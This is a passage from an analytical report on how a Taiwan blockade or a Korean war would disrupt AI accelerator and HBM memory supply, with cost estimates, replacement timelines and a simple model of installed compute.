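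Other estimates differ from Bloomberg's most on the cost of a blockade. The Institute for Economics and Peace puts it at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of global output, according to Vision of Humanity. That percentage is little more than half of Bloomberg's. The institute's figure for a full war, $10 trillion, is close to Bloomberg's. An earlier Bloomberg estimate, which The Columbian published, assumed that a war would also severely restrict supplies from South Korea and cut advanced electronics output by 85%. The 2026 version assumes a 75% cut, so it may understate the damage if a war spread to Korea.

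None of these totals measures the loss to AI directly. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic capacity at 62%, but TSMC does all its CoWoS packaging there, so accelerator production would fall by much more than 62%. Bloomberg Economics also warns that its figure for the United States may be too low, because a crisis that shut Taiwan's fabs could crash share prices and cut investment in AI.

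## How a Korean conflict could stop memory output

North Korea could hit most of South Korea's memory plants from its own territory. The Seoul area makes 81% of the country's chips, according to Bloomberg's *Putin, Kim and the $4 Trillion Threat on Cold War's Last Frontier* (2024), and North Korean rockets or short-range missiles can reach all of it. The plants can also stop without any fighting, because a power cut of a few minutes can ruin thousands of half-made wafers.

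Dan Blumenthal, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in The Washington Post in October 2026 that the public pays less attention to Korea's chips than to Taiwan's. According to *朝鮮半島若開戰 全球一年粗估恐損4兆美元*, UDN's Chinese-language summary of the commentary, Samsung and SK hynix supply nearly two-thirds of the HBM in AI accelerators, North Korea could attack large plants such as Samsung's at Pyeongtaek, and other countries could not quickly replace the lost output.

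Blumenthal's two-thirds estimate is probably too low. It is close to the two companies' share of all DRAM revenue, but they earn 83% of HBM revenue, so the vulnerability is more serious than the commentary suggests.

### A full war

Bloomberg expects an all-out war to begin with an artillery barrage on military, political and economic targets in Seoul. In 2024 North Korea tested precision rockets that could destroy chip plants within 70 kilometres of the border. The main HBM plants are farther away, with Samsung's Pyeongtaek complex and SK hynix's Icheon fabs roughly 90 to 100 kilometres from the border and Cheongju about 150. Short-range ballistic missiles, which can fly some 250 kilometres, could reach all three, but they are scarcer than artillery and rockets, and American and South Korean interceptors can sometimes stop them.

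North Korea could also damage the plants while attacking the two American bases in Pyeongtaek, Camp Humphreys and Osan Air Base. The US Seventh Air Force is based at Osan (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Andrew Michta's *Вирішальний театр* (2026), an essay on North Korea's war plans, warns that the North could strike both bases at once in the first hours of a war and overwhelm their air defences with thousands of shells.

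Memory output would probably stop before a missile hit any fab. Fabs store toxic and flammable gases, so managers would want to shut down as soon as shelling began. Many engineers would flee or be unable to get to work, and the army would call up others as reservists. Foreign engineers who service the machines would leave if their governments told them to.

A fuel shortage would affect memory output more slowly. South Korea imports nearly all its fuel by sea, as Taiwan does, but it gets 31% of its electricity from nuclear power and 33% from coal, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Reactors can run for more than a year without new fuel. If North Korea did not attack the reactors or power lines, South Korea would keep more of its electricity than Taiwan would in a long shipping stoppage.

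Replacing the lost plants would take at least two years, since that is the minimum time for adding memory capacity according to CEPA's *Korea Rivals Taiwan in Chip Prowess*. Buyers would have few other sources of memory in the meantime. DRAM and flash memory prices had already risen roughly 660% in a year, according to KEI's *Maximizing South Korea's AI Momentum*, and Apple had asked the US government for permission to buy Chinese memory.

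### North Korea's weapons and Russia's help

North Korea has been improving weapons that could reach the plants or their power supply. In June 2026 it tested upgraded systems designed to threaten South Korean airfields, ports and power facilities, according to *Fault Lines Daily Summary* (hutchinsong, 2026). In October it demonstrated drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles that use small AI models. Around the same time, Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, boasted that the North's low-flying missiles could evade detection, as Kim Sang-bae notes in *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*.

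A South Korean defence institute estimated in 2023 that the North had 80 to 90 nuclear warheads. *Kim Jong Un Wants Tactical Nuclear Weapons 'Across Multiple Domains'* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 Kim told officials to focus on using tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, "across multiple domains for different missions". North Korean state media is the only source for the speech, and outsiders cannot inspect the sites Kim visited.

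Russia has given North Korea military help in return for troops and munitions. North Korea has sent about 14,000 soldiers, and a group of governments that monitors sanctions concluded in May 2025 that Russia had supplied short-range air defences and electronic warfare equipment. North Korea is also learning from the war in Ukraine how its missiles perform in combat. On 17 November Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said Russia was receiving dozens of North Korean ballistic missiles a month and that their use was helping North Korea improve them, according to Deutsche Welle's *北韓為何沒有向俄羅斯增派3萬大軍？* (2026).

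Ukraine's military intelligence said on 26 November that North Korea had temporarily suspended deliveries of shells and KN-23 ballistic missiles to Russia in a dispute over Russia's approach to South Korea, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest*. The claim comes from one side in the war. If it is true and the pause lasts, North Korea will learn less from combat but keep more missiles at home.

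The number of American troops in South Korea has stayed about the same since at least 2024, but UDN reports that the United States has moved some air defence equipment to the Middle East and that the two allies have adjusted the scale of their joint exercises. Losing interceptors would seriously weaken the defence of the memory plants, because missiles are the weapons most likely to reach them.

### Limited strikes and coercion

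North Korea might attack a single target, or threaten to, in order to win concessions without starting a full war. It could stop memory output without hitting a fab. A strike on the substations that supply Pyeongtaek could shut the whole complex, and a threat to aircraft could close Incheon airport and hold up finished HBM. North Korea also has, by Michta's account, more than 100,000 special forces troops, whose wartime tasks include sabotaging airfields and supply lines.

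A cyberattack would be easier to deny. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry, a computer worm that the US government attributes to North Korea, spread through TSMC's fabs after a mistake in installing a new machine. TSMC needed about three days to recover and expected to lose about 3% of that quarter's revenue. A deliberate attack on a memory maker might do more harm, but chipmakers have had years to improve their defences.

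Armed clashes between the Koreas have so far not disrupted chip output. In 2010 North Korea sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and later shelled Yeonpyeong, an island near the disputed sea border, killing four people. Samsung still reported a record profit for the year. These clashes ended quickly and took place far from the chip plants, so they are weak evidence of how an attack on the power grid around Seoul would affect output.

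The collapse of the North Korean government could also disrupt production. American, South Korean and Chinese forces might rush to secure its nuclear weapons and fight each other. Bloomberg considers this scenario unlikely and assumes it would cut South Korean chip output by 20%. Buyers could not easily absorb even that loss while memory is so scarce.

### Power failures, strikes and political crises

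A memory wafer goes through hundreds of steps over roughly three months in the fab. Many of the machines work in a vacuum or at high temperature, with precise flows of gas. When the power fails, pumps stop, temperatures drift and the layer being added or etched comes out wrong. Loose particles can then contaminate the machine. Wafers waiting between steps can also spoil, because some freshly exposed surfaces react with air within hours. Backup generators and batteries usually protect safety and control systems but cannot run a whole plant.

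Even a short cut puts several months of work at risk:

wafers in process = wafers started per month × months each wafer spends in the fab

A fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month would have about 300,000 in process. If a power cut ruined a tenth of them, the fab would lose 30,000 wafers, or nine days of output. It would lose more output while engineers cleaned the machines, reset them and ran test wafers.

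Three past outages show how losses vary:

- In March 2018 a power cut of about half an hour at Samsung's Pyeongtaek complex cost the company around 50 billion won, or some $45 million.
- In June 2019 the power failed for 13 minutes at Yokkaichi in Japan, where Toshiba Memory and the American company Western Digital made flash memory together. Full production took about a month to return, and Western Digital expected to lose about six billion gigabytes of output.
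- In February 2021 a winter storm led the local utility to cut power to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas. Samsung had some warning, but the plant did not return to normal until about the end of March. The company counted 71,000 affected wafers and a loss of 300 to 400 billion won.

None of these plants was making HBM. A similar accident at an HBM plant would probably cost more now, because memory prices are much higher and the makers have already sold most of their output. It would still affect one site for weeks, whereas a war could close most of the industry for years.

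High fuel prices threaten memory output less than a power cut would. *South Korea's market crash shows how wars can hit global tech industry* (The Federal, March 2026) warned that higher energy prices could lead chipmakers to cut production. By May, the Bank of Korea expected chip exports to add 0.7 percentage points to economic growth that year and the Iran war to subtract 0.4, according to *AI chip exports outweigh Iran war impact on South Korea* (Iran International).

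Labour disputes have not stopped memory output either. In July 2024 thousands of Samsung workers joined the first strike in the company's history, but Samsung said production continued normally. Modern fabs are highly automated, so they can run for a time with fewer staff. Losing a small group of specialists could disrupt output more than a large general strike, a risk SK hynix faced in 2025 when its main supplier of bonding machines withdrew its service engineers.

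South Korea's recent political and financial crises had little effect on the fabs. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and parliament voted it down within hours. Chip exports that month were about 30% higher than a year earlier. On 4 March 2026, days after the Iran war began, the main share index fell by 12%, its largest one-day fall ever. Between late June and mid-July the index lost nearly $1.1 trillion in value, according to Gray, yet global DRAM shipments grew in the following quarter. A longer crisis could delay new plants by making it harder to raise money.

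### Where the $4 trillion estimate comes from

Blumenthal cites an estimate that a Korean war would cost the world more than $4 trillion in its first year, about 3.5% of global output. The figure probably comes from Bloomberg's 2024 study, which also gives $4 trillion but puts it at 3.9% of output. Both percentages match a $4 trillion loss if the world economy grew from about $103 trillion to $114 trillion between the estimates.

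Bloomberg's economists modelled four kinds of damage: lost factory output, disrupted shipping, new trade barriers between the American and Chinese sides, and falling financial markets. Their main assumptions and results for the first year were:

| | War | Collapse of the North Korean government |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in South Korean chip output | 80% | 20% |
| Fall in all South Korean manufacturing | 40% | 10% |
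| Fall in South Korean trade | 70% | 10% |
| Fall in trade between the United States and China | 50% | 10% |
| Loss of South Korean output | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| Loss of US output | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| Loss of global output | 3.9% | 0.5% |

The 80% assumption nearly matches the capital region's 81% share of South Korean chip production, so it amounts to assuming that almost every plant there stops and almost every plant elsewhere keeps running. Missiles might miss some plants near Seoul, but power cuts and missing staff could stop others farther south. If South Korea's HBM output also fell by 80%, the world would lose about two-thirds of its supply (80% of South Korea's 83% share).

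The estimate is also out of date. Bloomberg used 2018 trade data to measure how much other industries depend on chips and published the study before the latest rise in memory prices. Chips are now almost half of South Korea's exports, so the country would probably lose more today. Bloomberg warns that its results depend heavily on its assumptions. Losses would be smaller in a limited war that left more factories standing and could be larger if American and Chinese troops fought each other directly.

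Klement's *The cost of war* reports a similar loss for South Korea using a different model, Price of War. The model projects that a war would leave South Korea's output 31% lower after four years, Japan's 2.8% lower and China's 2.7% lower. South Korea's output fell much further in 1950–53, by more than 80%, according to The National Interest's *Why War with North Korea Could Cost Trillions of Dollars*. Bloomberg's estimate for a war over Taiwan is more than twice its figure for Korea, but the gap may be much smaller for AI because accelerators need parts from both places.

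### Why war is unlikely

Bloomberg calls the probability of war "very low", mainly because North Korea would almost certainly lose. Kim Jong Un would probably lose power, and his country would be in ruins. Kim Gunn, South Korea's nuclear envoy until February 2024, told Bloomberg that neither side had a reason to escalate. The two Koreas have avoided a major war since 1953, despite famine in the North and several deadly clashes.

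North Korea's recent conduct in Ukraine also suggests that it is cautious. Andrii Kovalenko, a former Ukrainian official, said North Korea had refused a Russian request for more than 30,000 extra troops and was limiting its part in the war while keeping good relations with both Moscow and Beijing. But Nate Ha of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged North Korea unlikely to accept talks based on a nuclear freeze (*Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026*).

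A small clash is much more likely than a war. In 2024 Wi Sung-lac, another former nuclear envoy, put the chance of a skirmish in the coming years at about 30% and warned that small-arms fire could escalate to machine guns and then artillery. Blumenthal thinks Russia's support and mixed American signals make miscalculation more likely. Kim's fear of defeat is a good reason not to plan a war, but it might not stop one that began by accident or that he started because he expected an attack.

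## Chips already installed and factories elsewhere

The accelerators already in data centres would keep working if war closed every chip plant in Taiwan and South Korea. In mid-2026 almost nine-tenths of their computing power came from chips less than two years old, so most of the accelerators could run for years. Stocks of finished and half-built accelerators would last only weeks, and factories in other countries could not yet replace TSMC's packaging plants or Korea's memory plants.

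### How much computing power is installed

Companies had bought about 33 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of accelerators by mid-2026. The quarterly sales listed in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* add up to 12.6 million H100e by June 2025, and the total grew 2.6-fold over the next year, according to Epoch AI figures reported by the news site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

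Epoch AI estimates most chip sales by dividing revenue by price. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimates that buyers spent $23.3 billion on the B300, an upgraded Blackwell, at about $43,000 each, which works out to 541,000 chips. Each has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so together they add 1.37 million H100e. Where revenue figures are missing, Epoch AI uses other methods, such as relying on outside analysts for Huawei's chips.

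Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper accelerators and 3 million of the newer, faster Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it may undercount Blackwells by about 15%. Its estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Companies bought about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the cumulative total would pass 50 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's forecast that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million H100e in 2026 is consistent with that.

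Some of these chips have not yet been installed. The estimate that 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in use assumes a three-month wait. With a six-month wait, Epoch AI estimates that about 12 million were in use. Huang recently said that equipment takes four to five months to start operating and that Nvidia hopes to cut this to about one month, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. After a stoppage, the computing power in use would therefore keep rising for some months as owners installed the last deliveries.

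Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They also want that computing power for their own products, so in a shortage they might rent less of it to OpenAI and Anthropic.

#### What the installed chips could do for users

At the end of 2025, the world had about 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips in large linked systems, roughly 40% of all AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates their output if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters. They would produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for requests of 25,000 tokens, and 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which AI agents often need.

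Epoch AI roughly estimates demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. If supply stayed at 6 billion while demand kept growing at that rate, demand would catch up in between two months and a year and a half. The range is wide because nobody outside the AI companies knows how large the models in use are. Even a year and a half is much shorter than the time needed to build a chip plant.

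Newer chips add more capacity for serving users than you would expect from their arithmetic speed alone. Epoch AI has an index of how many AI agents the world's chips could serve at once, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. The index rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while peak speed rose 2.6-fold, according to iXBT. Blackwells provided about 73% of this capacity but only half of the peak speed. The index measures theoretical capacity, and in a test with a newer model, Kimi K3, an upgraded Blackwell system produced only about half the calculated output.

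### How long accelerators last

Epoch AI estimates that an accelerator typically lasts three to six years. It doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because older chips make up so little of them. The accelerators sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, or 5% of the mid-2026 total.

Chip lifespan would matter much more if deliveries stopped. Companies bought more than 60% of the world's mid-2026 computing power during the previous 12 months. Those chips would start to wear out in mid-2028 if accelerators lasted three years, or in mid-2031 if they lasted six. So even with a three-year lifespan, the world would keep more than half of its computing power for two years, apart from early failures.

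The best-known figures on early failures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s. In 54 days, faulty accelerators interrupted the training 148 times and HBM faults another 72 times. At that rate, operators would see about nine faults a year for every 100 accelerators. Some of those faults probably needed only a restart or a repair, so the share of chips lost for good would be smaller.

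Owners also retire accelerators that still work, because newer ones do more calculation per unit of electricity. They would have no reason to do so if they could not buy replacements. Scarcity is already making old chips more valuable. Nvidia's Hopper chips first shipped in late 2022, and in November 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers renewing multi-year rentals of them had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia benefits if buyers think its chips hold their value, but customers would be unlikely to pay that much more for chips they expected to fail soon.

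Repairs would get harder in a long stoppage. Operators could reuse power supplies, cables and whole accelerators from broken servers, but they could not replace a failed memory stack, because the packaging plant bonds it to the same interposer as the logic dies.

### Stocks of chips and memory

In January 2026 Nvidia held finished products that had cost about $8.8 billion to make, enough for about four weeks of sales at the pace of the quarter to October 2026. In that quarter it had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, so the products it sold cost it about $29 billion, or $2.2 billion a week. Nvidia has probably built up more stock since January as sales have grown, so its finished stock may now last somewhat longer. Its half-built products would add little in a Taiwan crisis, because many would be stuck on the island unfinished.

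Nvidia has also promised to buy far more than it holds. Its commitments for supplies and production capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and the company attributed most of the rise to memory for the coming years, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia*. These contracts give Nvidia priority over other buyers, but it would receive nothing under them if the plants closed.

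Memory inventories are also low. Reuters reported in December 2025, citing TrendForce, that DRAM makers' inventories had fallen to two to four weeks of supply, from 13 to 17 weeks in late 2024. That figure covers all DRAM, and inventories of HBM may be even smaller because makers sell it under contract long before they produce it.

After the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC's logic dies and Korean HBM, Huawei kept making AI accelerators with parts it had stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025, largely with foreign parts, and expects the last of the Korean memory to go into another 430,000 in 2026.

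Stockpiled parts may also not fit newer chips. Most of Huawei's stockpiled Samsung memory was HBM2E, an older generation that doesn't fit its newest design, so the company had to keep making an older accelerator to use it up. Nvidia now changes its main design almost every year, so a stockpile of HBM3e bought for Blackwell would be of little use for Rubin, which needs HBM4.

### Logic and packaging plants outside Taiwan

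The following plants could help replace lost output from Taiwan or South Korea. Some of the dates are targets the companies announced in 2025, and several have slipped before.

| Plant | What it makes | Production | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm logic, including Blackwell dies | Since early 2025 | Packaging in Taiwan |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm logic | Third quarter of 2027 | Packaging in Taiwan |
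| TSMC Arizona, third and fourth fabs | 2 nm and 1.6 nm logic | 2029 and 2030 | Local packaging, which TSMC has yet to build |
| Samsung, Texas | 2 nm logic | Planned from 2026 | Packaging and Korean HBM |
| Intel, Arizona | 1.8 nm-class logic | Since late 2025 | New accelerator designs and Korean HBM |
| Intel, New Mexico | Advanced packaging | Already open | New package designs and Korean HBM |
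| Amkor, Arizona | Advanced packaging | Early 2028 | Korean HBM |
| Micron, Idaho | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 | HBM stacking, so far only in Asia |
| SK hynix, Indiana | HBM stacking and packaging | Second half of 2028 | Korean DRAM dies and Taiwanese base dies |

At its planned capacity, TSMC's first Arizona fab could have met most of the four main accelerator designers' 2025 demand for advanced logic, if other customers had given up their share. The fab started at 10,000 wafers a month, and TSMC planned to reach 30,000, according to Wikipedia's *TSMC Arizona*. The four designers spent about $7 billion on advanced logic in 2025, enough for 27,000 to 36,000 wafers a month at $16,000 to $22,000 each. Demand has grown a great deal since then, and Rubin needs a 3-nanometre process, which Arizona won't have until 2027.

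TSMC still cannot package these wafers in Arizona. It confirmed in April 2026 that early construction had begun on its first packaging plant there, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). But that plant may not provide the packaging that accelerators need most. New Electronics' *TSMC looks to compress Arizona fab construction into just two years* reported that the plant would focus on SoIC, which bonds dies directly on top of one another. SoIC does not place HBM beside the logic dies as CoWoS does, so CoWoS would stay in Taiwan under that plan. TSMC has also considered turning a later phase of the Arizona site into a packaging centre, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025).

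Intel's plant in New Mexico is the main alternative within the United States. Its packaging method, called EMIB, uses small silicon bridges set into the substrate instead of a large interposer. Nvidia would have to redesign its accelerators to use it, and the result would probably cost more, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. In an emergency, the redesign would matter far more than the extra cost, because engineers would have to lay out the package again, test it for heat and warping, and bring yields up.

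Amkor broke ground on its Arizona packaging plant in October 2025 and plans to start production in early 2028. It also does advanced packaging at Songdo, near Seoul, so a Korean war would threaten part of its existing capacity as well as the supply of memory chips.

Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, and Intel's newest fab in Arizona could both make advanced logic chips, but only for accelerators redesigned for those plants' manufacturing processes. Some of the Samsung plant's capacity is already committed to Tesla, which agreed in July 2025 to buy $16.5 billion of chips from it.

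TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, makes chips on older processes, of 12 nanometres and above. TSMC has offered a 12-nanometre base die for HBM4, so Kumamoto might in principle make base dies for SK hynix if Taiwan could not. TSMC planned a second Kumamoto fab that could make chips as advanced as 3 nanometres, but Tom's Hardware describes its construction as stalled. The plant TSMC is building in Dresden, Germany, will also use only older processes.

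TSMC is investing $265 billion in the United States and is considering fabs in Texas, according to Asianet Newsable. It is also discussing a role in Terafab, a very large chip plant that Elon Musk wants to build. Musk has said his companies would run the plant, but TSMC insists on running any fab it takes part in. Because the Texas fabs are only under consideration and TSMC's role in Terafab is unsettled, neither project belongs in an estimate of what would be available in the next few years.

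### Memory plants outside South Korea

Micron is the only large HBM maker outside South Korea, and its output would be far too small to replace that of the Korean companies. It expects the first wafers from its new Idaho fab in mid-2027, but new fabs take many months to reach full output, and the fab's DRAM dies would still have to be stacked to make HBM. Micron also planned an HBM packaging plant in Singapore, which it expected to contribute meaningfully from 2027, and it reportedly plans a new HBM fab in Hiroshima, Japan, that would start shipping around 2028.

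SK hynix's Indiana plant will stack and package HBM but will not make the DRAM dies, so it would soon run out of them if a war stopped the company's Korean fabs. The plant would be more useful if fighting or a closed airport cut off only SK hynix's Korean packaging lines, or if TSMC's Arizona fabs and an American packaging plant needed a local HBM supplier.

### China's own accelerators and memory

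China makes accelerators that depend much less on Taiwan. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Together they amount to 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. Cambricon, a smaller designer, sold about 110,000 of its main accelerator in 2025, each about a quarter as fast as an H100, and aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026.

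Memory limits Huawei's output more than logic does. SMIC, China's largest foundry, had capacity for roughly 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Making millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 wafers a month. But CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had only just started mass-producing HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM will be enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower type of memory, and most of the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

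Without foreign HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Nvidia had 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Huawei's accelerators will also remain slower, because SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors per unit area as the TSMC process used for Rubin.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which show that Huawei made about 530,000 H100e in 2025. A hundred times as much would be 53 million, more than double what Nvidia will ship in 2026. Both sources support the more relevant conclusion that Huawei has no realistic way to catch up this decade.

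China also has a smaller installed base. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100e, or about 6% of the world total, at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. Epoch AI's import records suggest that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. On either estimate, the United States would start with several times as much computing power as China if all new supplies from Taiwan and South Korea stopped. China would still have a small supply of new chips that did not need TSMC.

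### How long replacement would take

New chip plants in the United States have mostly taken between four and five years from announcement to production.

| Plant | Announced | Production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | May 2020 | Early 2025 | Nearly 5 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | December 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (expected) | Nearly 5 |
| Micron, Idaho | September 2022 | Mid-2027 (expected) | Nearly 5 |
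| SK hynix, Indiana | April 2024 | Second half of 2028 (expected) | About 4½ |
| Intel, Ohio | January 2022 | 2030 or 2031 (expected) | 8 to 9 |

TSMC originally expected its first Arizona fab to reach full production in 2024 and its second to open in 2026. It could not find enough skilled staff to install the equipment and had disputes with workers over safety and management, according to Fortune's *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). Samsung first aimed to open its Texas plant in 2024, and Intel originally planned to open its Ohio plant in 2025.

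Some of the delays came from a lack of money or customers. Intel slowed its Ohio project while its finances were poor, and Samsung had few buyers for its advanced chips until the Tesla contract. In a crisis, both problems would disappear. Governments could also speed up permits. TSMC says it wants to cut construction time in Arizona to two years.

Some steps would take time even with unlimited money. After a company installs its tools, it can need up to a year to qualify the production lines and raise output, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025), and longer for the newest processes. It would first have to wait for the equipment.

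Losing Taiwan's engineers could further slow work at factories elsewhere. Early yields at TSMC's Arizona fab were better than those of comparable plants in Taiwan, which suggests that the company's methods can work abroad. But TSMC achieved those yields while its engineers in Taiwan could still travel, answer questions and send over tested recipes.

Published guesses at how long it would take to replace Taiwan's chip industry range from 20 months to 15 years. TSMC has scheduled about 20 months for its newest fab in Tainan, but that fab will have experienced staff nearby and will add only a little to Taiwan's output. Fifteen years looks more reasonable for the whole industry, since TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020 and its construction timetable for six fabs and two packaging plants there extends beyond 2030.

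AI companies use only about a tenth of the world's advanced logic, so the fabs in Arizona and Texas could cover a good part of their needs by 2028 if governments and customers gave AI chips priority. Replacing the packaging capacity would take longer. Amkor's plan allows a little over two years for a single plant, and TSMC's CoWoS lines were on course for more than 100,000 wafers a month in 2026. Allowing for equipment queues and low early yields, rebuilding that much capacity outside Taiwan would probably take three to five years.

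Korean memory would probably take longer to replace, perhaps four to six years. Micron's Idaho fab will have taken nearly five years to produce its first wafers, and matching SK hynix and Samsung would require several fabs of that size, plus lines for stacking the chips. If the Korean plants were undamaged, they could restart within weeks or months, as other memory plants have after power cuts. Buyers would then have little need for the replacements.

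## Accelerator supply under different disruptions: a worked estimate

If Taiwan's chip output stopped for two years, the world would have about a fifth of the AI computing power it would otherwise have had. This estimate comes from a simple model of the installed base, sales growth and the share of production that would survive. The model is an original illustration, not a published forecast, and readers can change its assumptions.

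### The model

The model tracks the world's computing power one year at a time:

K next year = K − dK + S

K is the installed base in H100-equivalents (H100e), d is the share of accelerators that fail or retire in a year, and S is new sales during the year.

The estimate starts at the end of 2026. By the end of 2025, companies had bought 20 million H100e, including 4.5 million in the last quarter, and Epoch AI estimates that sales grow 2.5-fold a year. On these figures, companies buy 33 million H100e during 2026 and own 53 million by the end of the year. Without a disruption, they would buy another 82 million in 2027 and 206 million in 2028.

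Growth could be slower than that. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. By contrast, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100e.

The model assumes that 5% of accelerators drop out each year, a low rate because most of them are new. Each disruption begins on 1 January 2027, and the scarcest part limits sales:

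- **Three-month stoppage.** No accelerators ship for a quarter. The plants then reopen undamaged, but their output and expansion plans run three months late from then on.
- **Loss of Korean HBM.** Sales fall to 18% of the undisturbed level, which was Micron's share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research.
- **Loss of Taiwanese output.** TSMC does roughly 90% of the world's advanced packaging, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints. ASE and other Taiwanese companies do much of the rest, so the model lets 5% of sales continue.
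- **Loss of both.** Some of the packaging outside Taiwan is in South Korea, and the surviving plants would have little memory to work with. The model lets 2% of sales continue, much of it from Chinese factories.

| Case | End of 2027 (million H100e) | End of 2028 (million H100e) | Share of undisturbed level, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | 133 | 332 | 100% |
| Three-month stoppage | 105 | 263 | 79% |
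| Loss of Korean HBM | 65 | 99 | 30% |
| Loss of Taiwanese output | 54 | 62 | 19% |
| Loss of both | 52 | 54 | 16% |

Losing South Korea as well as Taiwan makes little difference within two years. Its main effect would be to slow the later recovery.

Without a disruption, the world would reach the Korean case's 99 million H100e around September 2027, about 16 months earlier. For the Taiwanese case's total, the gap is about 22 months.

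The model counts an accelerator as soon as a company buys it. If installation takes three months, only about 42 million H100e would be working at the end of 2026. Owners would install the other 11 million over the following months, so the computing power in use would rise by about a quarter even after a complete halt in supply, and developers might hardly notice the loss at first.

### Why lost sales matter more than worn-out chips

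Without a disruption, 82 million of the 133 million H100e that the world would own at the end of 2027 would come from sales during that year. Retirements would remove fewer than 3 million. A complete halt in supply would therefore reduce computing power about 30 times as much in its first year as retirements would.

The gap widens with time, because a country relying on its existing chips would keep most of them but get almost none of the new ones it expected. At the end of 2028, about 48 million of the original 53 million H100e would still be running, but they would equal only 14% of the total expected without a disruption.

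### Which assumptions matter most

The table below changes one assumption at a time and shows the effect on the installed base at the end of 2028.

| Case | Changed assumption | Original result (million H100e) | New result (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption | Sales double each year instead of growing 2.5-fold | 332 | 242 |
| Three-month stoppage | Plants lose one quarter's output but expand on schedule | 263 | 319 |
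| Loss of Korean HBM | Micron's output stays at its late-2026 level | 99 | 64 |
| Loss of Korean HBM | Designers use a third less memory per H100e | 99 | 125 |
| Loss of Taiwanese output | Plants reopen after 12 months and growth resumes | 62 | 134 |
| Loss of Taiwanese output | 10% of sales continue instead of 5% | 62 | 76 |
| Loss of Taiwanese output | 15% of accelerators drop out each year instead of 5% | 62 | 52 |

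The length of the closure matters most. If Taiwan's plants reopened undamaged after a year, the world would have more than twice as much computing power at the end of 2028 as it would if they stayed shut. Tripling the rate at which accelerators go out of service has a much smaller effect.

The Korean result is an upper estimate, because it assumes that Micron would expand as fast as the whole industry had been expected to. Under that assumption, Micron alone would have to supply memory for 37 million H100e in 2028, more than the whole world bought in 2026. If Micron could not expand at all, the Korean case would be similar to the Taiwanese one.

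Accelerators already in packaging would slightly reduce the effect of a Korean stoppage. Epoch AI assumes that HBM goes into packaging about eight weeks before an accelerator ships, so Taiwan's plants could keep delivering for roughly that long, which would add about 7 million H100e.

The starting figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI says its 90% ranges for most chips extend about a factor of 1.5 above or below the central estimate. If past and future sales were off by the same proportion, every total in the table would change by that proportion, but the percentages would stay the same.

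### The shortage that already exists

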